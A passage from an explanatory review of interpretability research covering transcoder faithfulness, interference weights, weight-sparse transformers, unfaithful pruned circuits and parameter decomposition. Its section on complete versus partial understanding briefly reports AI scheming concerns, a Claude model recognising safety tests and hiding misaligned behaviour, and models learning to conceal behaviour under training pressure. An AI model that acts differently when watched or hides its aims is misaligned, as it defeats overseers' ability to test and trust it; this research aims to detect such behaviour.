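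One reader objected that the example may show only that this CLT missed one middle-layer feature. Lange and colleagues replied that their claim is that CLTs miss such features, and that the penalty makes the omission systematic. They said they were working on more cases. For now, the toy network supports the general claim much better than the licence example does, because Gemma's true circuit is unknown. Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma may use a shallow lookup and that the extra structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, like the special feature Olah's transcoder learned for a repeated input.

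The lookup features for addition may be a related case, because other research suggests that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. In a multi-laboratory review, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders miss this structure because sparse training preserves information but not geometry.

### Does a missing step matter?

Lange and colleagues argue that a one-layer account of the Boolean function isn't faithful enough, even though a single layer can compute the function. In their view, a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the problem, and perfect reconstruction alone doesn't do that.

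One objector accepted that the steps differ but held that this matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The four-neuron lookup table described above fails on some of these. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real network has e = 1.5 and outputs 0.5, while the table outputs 0. Lange and colleagues thought the test worth trying, perhaps on language models too, but they don't accept it as a definition of faithfulness. Two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, yet an explanation of one would be wrong about the other. The objector was content to let others define faithfulness but still cared only about the predictions.

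The two positions differ less than they seem to if predictions include the effects of changing an intermediate value. The lookup table gets these effects wrong even on ordinary inputs, since it predicts that setting e to 0 doesn't change the answer. Changing the running total halfway through would also distinguish the two multiplication programs. Shabalin and Piotrowski set this kind of standard by requiring that changes to the replacement model have the same effect as changes to the original.

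*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the field in practice calls a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) faithful when its outputs match the original model's, and that this test can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. This understates the existing checks, because researchers also suppress a CLT's features and measure the effect in the original model, as the paper acknowledges.

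But that check can confirm a wrong graph. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a lookup feature writes e = 1 and g = 1 in the first layer and the answer in the second. According to the CLT, suppressing this feature should remove the answer. Subtracting the feature's first-layer output from the real network sets e and g to 0, which turns off the second-layer neuron, so the answer disappears as predicted. The experiment succeeds even though the direct connection it was meant to test doesn't exist. Finding the mistake would require changing e while leaving the feature alone, and nothing in the graph gives a reason to do that.

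### Changing how transcoders are trained

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoders instead of joining them into one vector. Writing to N layers would then count as N instead of √N. They hadn't tested this, but another researcher who tried it briefly on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. One likely reason is that the penalty still applies tanh to the total. In the example above, a feature that writes to two layers would have a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96, still far less than the 1.52 for two features. To remove this advantage, the penalty would have to apply tanh to each layer separately.

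Summing also has a drawback, because merging helps keep the description short. Lindsey and colleagues used summed lengths for their crosscoders, but noted that joining the decoders gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features.

Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A CLT could still merge steps inside the window, and even a two-layer window would hide the second step of the Boolean network. Lindsey and colleagues tried windows of different sizes on crosscoders and found that performance changed steadily between one layer and all of them, with no intermediate size standing out.

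Training could also target the mechanism directly by penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. The Jacobian describes how outputs respond to small changes in the input. When Olah added this penalty, it removed the feature for the repeated input but left some other features slightly distorted. The same penalty should detect the missing step in the Boolean network. When the answer is true, raising e slightly raises i by the same amount, but the output of a CLT with no active second-layer features doesn't change. Olah tested the penalty only on a single layer, and doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds small responses that aren't worth copying.

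The newest training method, from Zhuo and colleagues in November 2026, ranks a token's features across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base and keeps the strongest 360, instead of keeping ten in every layer, so the CLT can use more features for the layers that are hard to reconstruct. They compared its results with those of the older JumpReLU method on the same 100 prompts.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
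|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One budget for all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The shared budget does best on every measure, but it doesn't discourage shortcuts. The ranking multiplies a feature's activation by the length of its joined decoders, so writing to more layers makes a feature more likely to be kept. Requiring ten features in every layer prevents any layer from having none, but it can't ensure that those features describe what the layer actually computes. It also had the lowest replacement score of the three. A higher replacement score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because shorter paths raise it whether or not the steps they leave out were real. Zhuo and colleagues didn't test whether their features follow Qwen's own steps.

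## A one-layer language model written out as 331 million connections

An attribution graph describes a network's computation on a single prompt, but the virtual weights behind it are the same for every prompt. Reading those weights directly would show how the network works on all its inputs. The main obstacle is interference weights, which are useless or harmful virtual weights that exist only because features share dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these may be "the fundamental bottleneck" in analysing whole models, and that Anthropic designed attribution graphs largely to avoid them.

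### Why unrelated features connect

The virtual weight between two features is zero only if the direction one writes is perpendicular to the direction the other reads. In a residual stream with 256 dimensions, thousands of features have to overlap. If the directions were random, a typical virtual weight would be about 1/16 of the largest possible. But 4,096 features writing to the stream and 4,096 reading from it make 16.8 million pairs, and the strongest would reach about a third of the largest possible weight by chance.

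Training corrects an overlap only when the overlap raises the loss. A wrong connection between two features makes predictions worse if they are often active together. If they never are, even a large connection does no harm, because the target stays off whenever the source is active. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network with two sets of 100 features that were never active at the same time. Virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative.

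A weight's size alone doesn't show whether it is interference. In another toy network, Olah and colleagues forced 128 features through 16 dimensions, which gives 16,384 virtual weights. The function they trained the network to compute has only about 205 real connections, and the real and interference weights overlapped in size.

### Correcting for which features are active together

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with a feature in 18L, their small research model, that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the strongest virtual weights to it had no clear link to games. To filter them out, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a statistic about how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

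ERA = V × E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ],

where E is the average over a large sample of tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when *j* is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average direct contribution of *i* to *j* while *j* is active, counting all other tokens as zero. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ].

It gives more weight to tokens on which *j* is strongly active, because weak activations are often hard to interpret. Some invented numbers show how it behaves:

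| Pair of features | Virtual weight | E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ] | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together, barely connected | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| The source always switches the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by TWERA made the game feature's connections much easier to read. Another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated concepts dropped out.

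However, Ameisen and colleagues found that many tiny virtual weights get high TWERA scores just because their features are often active together. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero even though it works perfectly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the texts used to gather the statistics as well as on the weights.

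### Writing out a whole transformer

Neither ERA nor TWERA measures whether a connection affects the network's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough to write out in full. It has 2.9 million parameters and one layer, with four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window holds up to 1,024 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every path between nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices.

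Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every connection. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, or 5,120 in all.

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Logits | Residual stream | 21.0 million |
| Inputs | Features | Residual stream | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | Residual stream | 16.8 million |
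| Inputs | Logits | OV circuits of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs | Features | OV circuits of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs | Inputs | QK circuits of four heads | 104.9 million |

The model has 331,350,016 connections, about 115 times its number of parameters. Its small vocabulary keeps this total far below the 62.5 billion entries of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model. As in the local replacement models for Haiku, error terms make the predictions match the original model's exactly. No virtual weight accounts for these error terms.

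### Completing "ACETYLCHOLINE"

The training data includes capitalised titles of academic papers, and the model can complete the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Each of the model's three paths to the output boosts a different wrong token most, which is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" is the only token that all three score fairly highly.

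The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects one token directly to another, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions. They estimate this as the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight *w* into the logit of one token, the estimate is

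½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where *s* is the activation of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present) and *p* is the probability the model gives to the target token. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it:

E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + c·s·w],

where *c* is 1 if the target is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose one weight of 3 promotes a token with probability 0.0001, and another weight of 1 promotes a token with probability 0.1. When their source is present, their effectiveness is 0.00045 and 0.045, so the smaller weight is 100 times as effective. Removing the smaller weight raises the loss by 0.93 when its token is correct and lowers it by 0.07 when it isn't. So the weight helps only if its token is correct more than about 7% of the time. If the larger weight's token is never correct, removing that weight always lowers the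 loss slightly.

In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorted by effectiveness, the top tokens are "T" and "E", followed by other plausible upper-case continuations.

Some large virtual weights make sense. One feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to a Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic weights down the list but leaves other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

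Reading connections one family at a time can also mislead. Token position has little net effect on a feature for line breaks in code, even though the feature's largest positive weights come directly from positions. Positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant total. Attention also brings in the evidence that the text is code. The most effective direct weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to the wrong kind of whitespace.

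### How many connections matter

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Training had lowered the loss by 4.94 nats (the unit of loss) compared with giving every token equal probability.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
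| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

This works much better than removing the smallest weights first. But when only 1% of the weights are left, roughly as many as in the original model, performance is far worse.

The most effective weights are nearly all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones are mixed, so no cutoff on effectiveness separates them.

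Measuring helpfulness directly takes a lot of computation, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues averaged the effect of each weight in a random sample of 7,765 over a billion tokens, and found that 47.6% were helpful on average. Even counting only weights with a statistically clear effect, tens of percent were helpful, which means a one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

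A more hopeful finding is that the top 2.43% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total benefit from the helpful weights. In the whole model, this would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Turner and colleagues write that if all 8 million were easy to interpret, this would be closer to a readable version of the network than anyone had come before.

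The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Keeping 99% of the total instead of 90% requires 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million, and it is unclear which target is the better guide. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which can differ from the effect of removing them together. For example, if two weights promote the same correct token, removing either may do little harm while removing both does a lot. Also, 2.43% of the sample is only 189 weights, and finding the others would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

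### Adding more layers

Because the model has only one layer, it avoids the growth in paths that makes deep networks hard to explain. If it had more layers of the same size, each with its own transcoder, the path counting used for attention-only transformers would apply. Each added layer's four heads would multiply the number of paths from the input by five, and the number of connections in each new QK circuit by about 25.

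| Layers | Parameters | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 million | 331 million |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 5.0 billion |
| 3 | 4.5 million | 104 billion |
| 4 | 5.2 million | 2.5 trillion |

A list of connections between features grows with the square of the number of features, even if it ignores attention. The 30 million transcoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that large models may eventually need billions of features. Most deep transformers also normalise the residual stream, so multiplying their matrices no longer gives exact connection strengths for every input.

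### A better filter or a better basis

Turner and colleagues suspect that no method of scoring individual weights will do much better than theirs. Their effectiveness score already filters out most of the weights that do nothing, and a large share of the remaining weights are helpful. They think the problem is the basis, the set of units that the connections run between. The same network can have dense connections in one basis and sparse ones in another.

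For instance, suppose 1,000 tokens that end words each promote the same 2,000 tokens that begin words. Connecting individual tokens takes 2 million virtual weights, and a good filter should keep them all because they are all helpful. Adding a unit for "the word has ended" would reduce this to 3,000 connections, 1,000 into the unit and 2,000 out of it. Turner and colleagues suggest grouping tokens in this way, by language or part of speech. They also note that some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too.

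Better filters can help when a short list of real connections exists. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, tested one on the toy network with 128 features. Their method learns a ranking of the virtual weights. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked weights and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss, so the ranking accounts for how weights work together. The method separated real from interference weights far better than size, ERA or TWERA did, and removing the lowest-ranked weights even improved the network. But that network was built with about 205 real connections, and the list for a language model's tokens and features may not be similarly short.

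*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the basis by approximating each of GPT-2 small's 48 trained attention and MLP weight matrices as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates new units with few connections.

### Training transcoders to have few connections

In 2025, one researcher trained transcoders to have few connections, instead of filtering the connections afterwards, and left the language model itself unchanged. The experiment used cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and sparse autoencoders for its attention layers. Every virtual weight had a switch, and training penalised each switch that stayed on. After training, a feature could receive input only from the same small set of earlier features, whatever the text, whereas in Farnik and colleagues' method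 the strong connections can differ from token to token. Switches can also keep negative weights, so they preserve inhibition, which is lost with TWERA.

During training, the transcoders ran in two ways. In one, they read the language model's true activity, as usual. In the other, the sparse version, each feature received only what its remaining connections carried from earlier features. An additional penalty kept the two results similar, to discourage the sparse version from computing the same outputs in a different way. The sparse version still used attention patterns from the original model and didn't explain them.

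Allowing more connections made the reconstruction more accurate, but only up to a point, because errors accumulated from layer to layer even with every connection in place. Many features never became active. With about 100 connections for a typical feature, many features and connections made sense. One feature, for example, responded to capitalised words after "of". But the researcher doubted that these revealed much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders would, and expected clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

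Getting down to 20 may require a better basis. Transcoders tend to learn many narrow features instead of a general one, so a later feature might need separate connections from features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other animals. One connection from a general "animal" feature would replace them, but the switches can't create that feature if the transcoder hasn't learned it.

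## Transformers trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. Most attempts to explain a language model begin after training, when nearly every unit already connects to nearly every other. The sparsely connected transcoders for Pythia-70M applied a similar idea to a substitute for the model. Because these models are themselves sparse, explaining them requires no substitute and no error terms.

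Sparse weights slow the growth in the number of paths through a network but don't stop it. If each unit passes its output to 1,000 others, a signal can take a billion paths in three steps. With four connections per unit it can take only 64, but ten steps still allow about a million. Gao and colleagues therefore study one narrow task at a time and remove every part of the model that isn't needed for it.

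### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. At first, every weight can be nonzero. The limit then tightens over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero in the sparsest models. A milder limit on activations leaves about a quarter of the neurons and attention values nonzero at any time.

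One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, much like the direct path in an attention-only transformer. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode common pairs of tokens.

A zero weight can't interfere with anything. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the guarantee of no interference weights as the big advantage of weight sparsity, but says it comes at a "terrible cost" because the models are very expensive to train.

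### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. They look for the smallest circuit that performs each task, and they build circuits from very small parts. A node is a single neuron, a single entry in an attention head's query, key or value vector, or the point where a layer reads or writes one channel (one dimension) of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search works as follows:

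1. Give every node an adjustable number. The node belongs to the circuit if its number is positive.
2. Freeze all other nodes at their average activity over the training data, for every prompt and every token.
3. Adjust the numbers to reduce both the prediction error on the task and the size of the circuit. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so this step treats it as a smooth curve.
4. Keep the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

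A circuit that passes is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, freezing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the researchers rescale and shift the final scores before measuring the loss. This makes the circuits look slightly better than they are, and they are unsure whether it is principled.

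### Closing a string, node by node

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and a string that opens with a single mark must close with a single mark. The model reads the opening bracket and mark as one token, either (" or ('. Its circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues are confident that they understand all of it:

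1. The token's embedding uses one residual channel for double marks and another for single ones.
2. Two neurons in the MLP of layer 0 combine these channels. One writes a positive number to channel 985 for either kind of mark. The other writes to channel 460, with a positive number for double marks and a negative number for single ones.
3. In layer 10, an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
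4. The copied number raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. The mark then receives about 94% of the attention, so the head outputs 0.94 if the mark's value is 1 and −0.94 if it is −1. The following count fits this description and matches the published totals.

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges to the next part |
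|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 reads two channels | 2 | 4 |
| Two neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 0 writes to channels 985 and 460 | 2 | none, the residual stream carries them |
| Layer 10 reads channels 985 and 460 | 2 | 2 |
| Query, key and value | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 10 writes the result | 1 | – |

The circuit runs from token to prediction without using the layers between 0 and 10. Unlike an attribution graph, it also explains why the head attends where it does, and the same circuit applies to every prompt in the task.

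The explanation doesn't cover everything these parts do. The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues also tested the constant query on ordinary training text. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the simplification keeps about 82% of what the query contributes.

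### Counting brackets and tracking variables

Another task is to close a list with "]", or with "]]" if the list is nested inside another list. An attention head in layer 2 detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A head in layer 4 then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

This explanation predicts a mistake. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete, unpruned model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. They could also make the complete model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. These predictions are the best evidence in the paper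 that a circuit describes the model it came from, because they concern new inputs and the whole network.

Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit before publishing it, removing some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaling others to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the removed parts have another 1,217.

Their account of variable types is less complete. A later use of a variable called "current" should be followed by ".add" if the program set it to an empty set, and by "+=" if the program set it to a string. The model seems to solve this in two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" onto the token for the empty set or string. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to a token with a matching name and copies its type. This resembles an induction head, which also depends on an earlier head to label the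 token it attends to.

The two heads use seven query-key and value channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues say only that they "believe" the model works this way, and present the result as a partially interpretable computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that such circuits are harder to explain completely, but that the partial explanations still predict the model's behaviour. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose all three because they looked simple.

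### What sparsity costs

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because training can select from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer of them.

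These scaling experiments kept the number of layers constant, so they don't show how circuits grow with depth. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Training on more text usually improved predictions and made circuits larger.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones. Modern processors get much of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits suited to scattered weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware couldn't close it. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model with this method.

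Gao and colleagues therefore tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one. At each attention or MLP layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. During training, text passes through part of one model, crosses a bridge, and finishes in the other, with the aim of matching the dense model's predictions. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but a four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers, which gives 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so they used only passes that switch models once.

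They then edited one channel of the sparse model and translated the edit to the dense model. Changing the channel for quotation-mark type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make a line starting with "return" look like one starting with "while", had a weaker effect in the expected direction. Both experiments suggest that the two models represent these facts in related ways, but don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

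### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the circuits looked readable. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits. Drori then found that the circuits often didn't match the models.

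One test used a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

Pruning can create behaviour like this, depending on which nodes it removes. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score of "when" after female names and another subtracts 5. The two effects cancel in the full model, but a circuit that keeps only the first node gives "when" a higher score after female names.

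Even on sensible tasks, some parts behave differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit still gets the answer because the remaining value nodes respond only to names. Another node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned circuit.

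The last test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model on examples where the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of those found circuits that used only the second rule and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

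Normalisation makes the problem worse. If the full model writes 10 towards the right answer in a vector of length 100, dividing by the length leaves 0.1. A circuit that writes only 1 in a vector of length 5 gets 0.2. Drori found that preventing this rescaling made the circuits much larger, and made them generalise better in one model but worse in another.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The results also don't directly refute the circuits for Python. Drori set excluded nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. One commenter was surprised, because they had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits, but called the evidence that nodes change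 their behaviour "very crisp". Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Their bracket circuit is better supported than most because its predictions held for the unpruned model.

Another commenter, who works on splitting a network's parameters into components, had seen similar failures and suggested a stricter test. After someone selects a circuit, an adversary restores whichever excluded nodes do the most damage. In the example above, restoring the node that subtracts 5 would expose the false circuit. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

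Later experiments on other models point to the same weaknesses. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, choosing those with small weights. All 26 heads of the known circuit for indirect object identification remained, but the heads that normally promote the right name now suppressed it. The model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time, far below chance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 story prompts. Nearly all the circuits reproduced the full model's prediction, but for some prompts, removing the circuit left much of the right token's probability intact, so the model evidently had other routes to the same answer outside the circuit.

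### Explaining one weight at a time

Studying individual weights in the whole model avoids the problems of pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

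A rule for a weight had to meet three conditions. Keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight completely. Keeping it only where the rule did not apply could undo at most 25%. The rule could also cover no more than half of the text. The table shows how many nonzero weights reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
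|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, also dense | 0.4% |

The advantage of sparse training therefore doesn't depend on pruning or on the choice of task. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. But most weights have no short rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not how it works with other weights to produce an answer.

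### Complete or partial understanding

Sparse models are far too small and expensive to be useful in themselves, so the case for studying them depends on the value of complete explanations. Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, defends the pursuit of such explanations in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A model's behaviour may fit several hypotheses, especially if the model could be scheming (hiding its real aims). Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

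Gao's other main argument is that future systems may be very different from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. A method that merely seems to work can fail without warning. A commenter who agrees adds that training against a partial signal of bad behaviour gives the model an incentive to hide that behaviour, and that a full explanation may be harder to evade.

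Gao thinks progress towards this goal can be measured. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and left out the MLP layers. Sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that this compares an existing model with models trained to be readable. Every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests, which Gao takes as a sign of how much room there is to improve. The next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1.

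Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind once pursued complete explanations, and they explain why they gave up that goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days before Gao's essay. Their leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, in which a very incomplete understanding was enough to repair a safety test. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoder features, despite years of work on those features.

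The Google DeepMind team also thinks that researchers need practical tasks to avoid fooling themselves. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate without learning how useful a lower but nonzero error was. It learned much more when it tried them on specific tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on their features to handle unfamiliar data better, but mostly they didn't.

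Nanda and colleagues suspect networks combine some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Existing successes in explaining networks come from the clear structure. The messy rules may resist explanation, partly because other components often compensate when a researcher removes one. Since the team thinks very powerful AI could arrive within two to five years, it prefers work that can help by then. The team still considers complete explanation a reasonable bet for some researchers, provided they judge their work by results on real tasks.

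The disagreement is partly about how much the unexplained remainder matters. In the Claude example, the direction that researchers subtracted might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused the behaviour that the subtraction seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but think it unlikely. Gao's kind of explanation could settle whether it happened.

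But being certain of the answer to even one such question may require understanding nearly the whole model. As a commenter on Gao's essay argues, a perfect answer has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change it. Drori's circuits are a small example of this difficulty, because they looked complete until someone compared them with the parts left out. A good partial answer is often enough for ordinary debugging, but it is much weaker evidence that a model has no rare and dangerous behaviour. The case for Gao's programme is strongest when the goal is to rule out such behaviour.

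Gao and colleagues also suggest the narrower project of building a bridged sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would require less computation than explaining a frontier model on all text, and it could support a safety case even if most of the model stayed unexplained. Their evidence that bridges could support such an explanation is the two edits to a four-layer model.

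## Splitting a network's parameters instead of each layer's activity

Sparse training produces a new model with few connections. Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into simpler parts that add up to the original weights. Transcoders describe what each layer does, and a researcher then has to join the descriptions. In parameter decomposition, one part can span several layers, so a mechanism that runs through three layers could be a single part.

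### Three aims for the parts

All the weights of a network can go into one long list, a vector θ. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write this vector as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each component is as long as θ and may have nonzero entries in any layer. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single direction in parameter space would still hold that fact. Changing the weights along this direction would alter the output when the network uses the fact, but on any other input one could remove the component without effect.

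Endlessly many sums equal θ, so the method needs some way to choose among them. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them on any input, and each should be simple. Training minimises one loss for each aim:

1. **Faithfulness.** This loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
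2. **Minimality.** For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It adds up the *k* components with the highest estimates and runs the network with only those weights. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
3. **Simplicity.** This loss is Σ|λ|ᵖ, where λ runs over the singular values of every matrix in the active components and *p* is between 0 and 1. With *p* = 1/2, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 costs 1, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 costs 1.41. The loss therefore favours matrices of low rank, which have few nonzero singular values.

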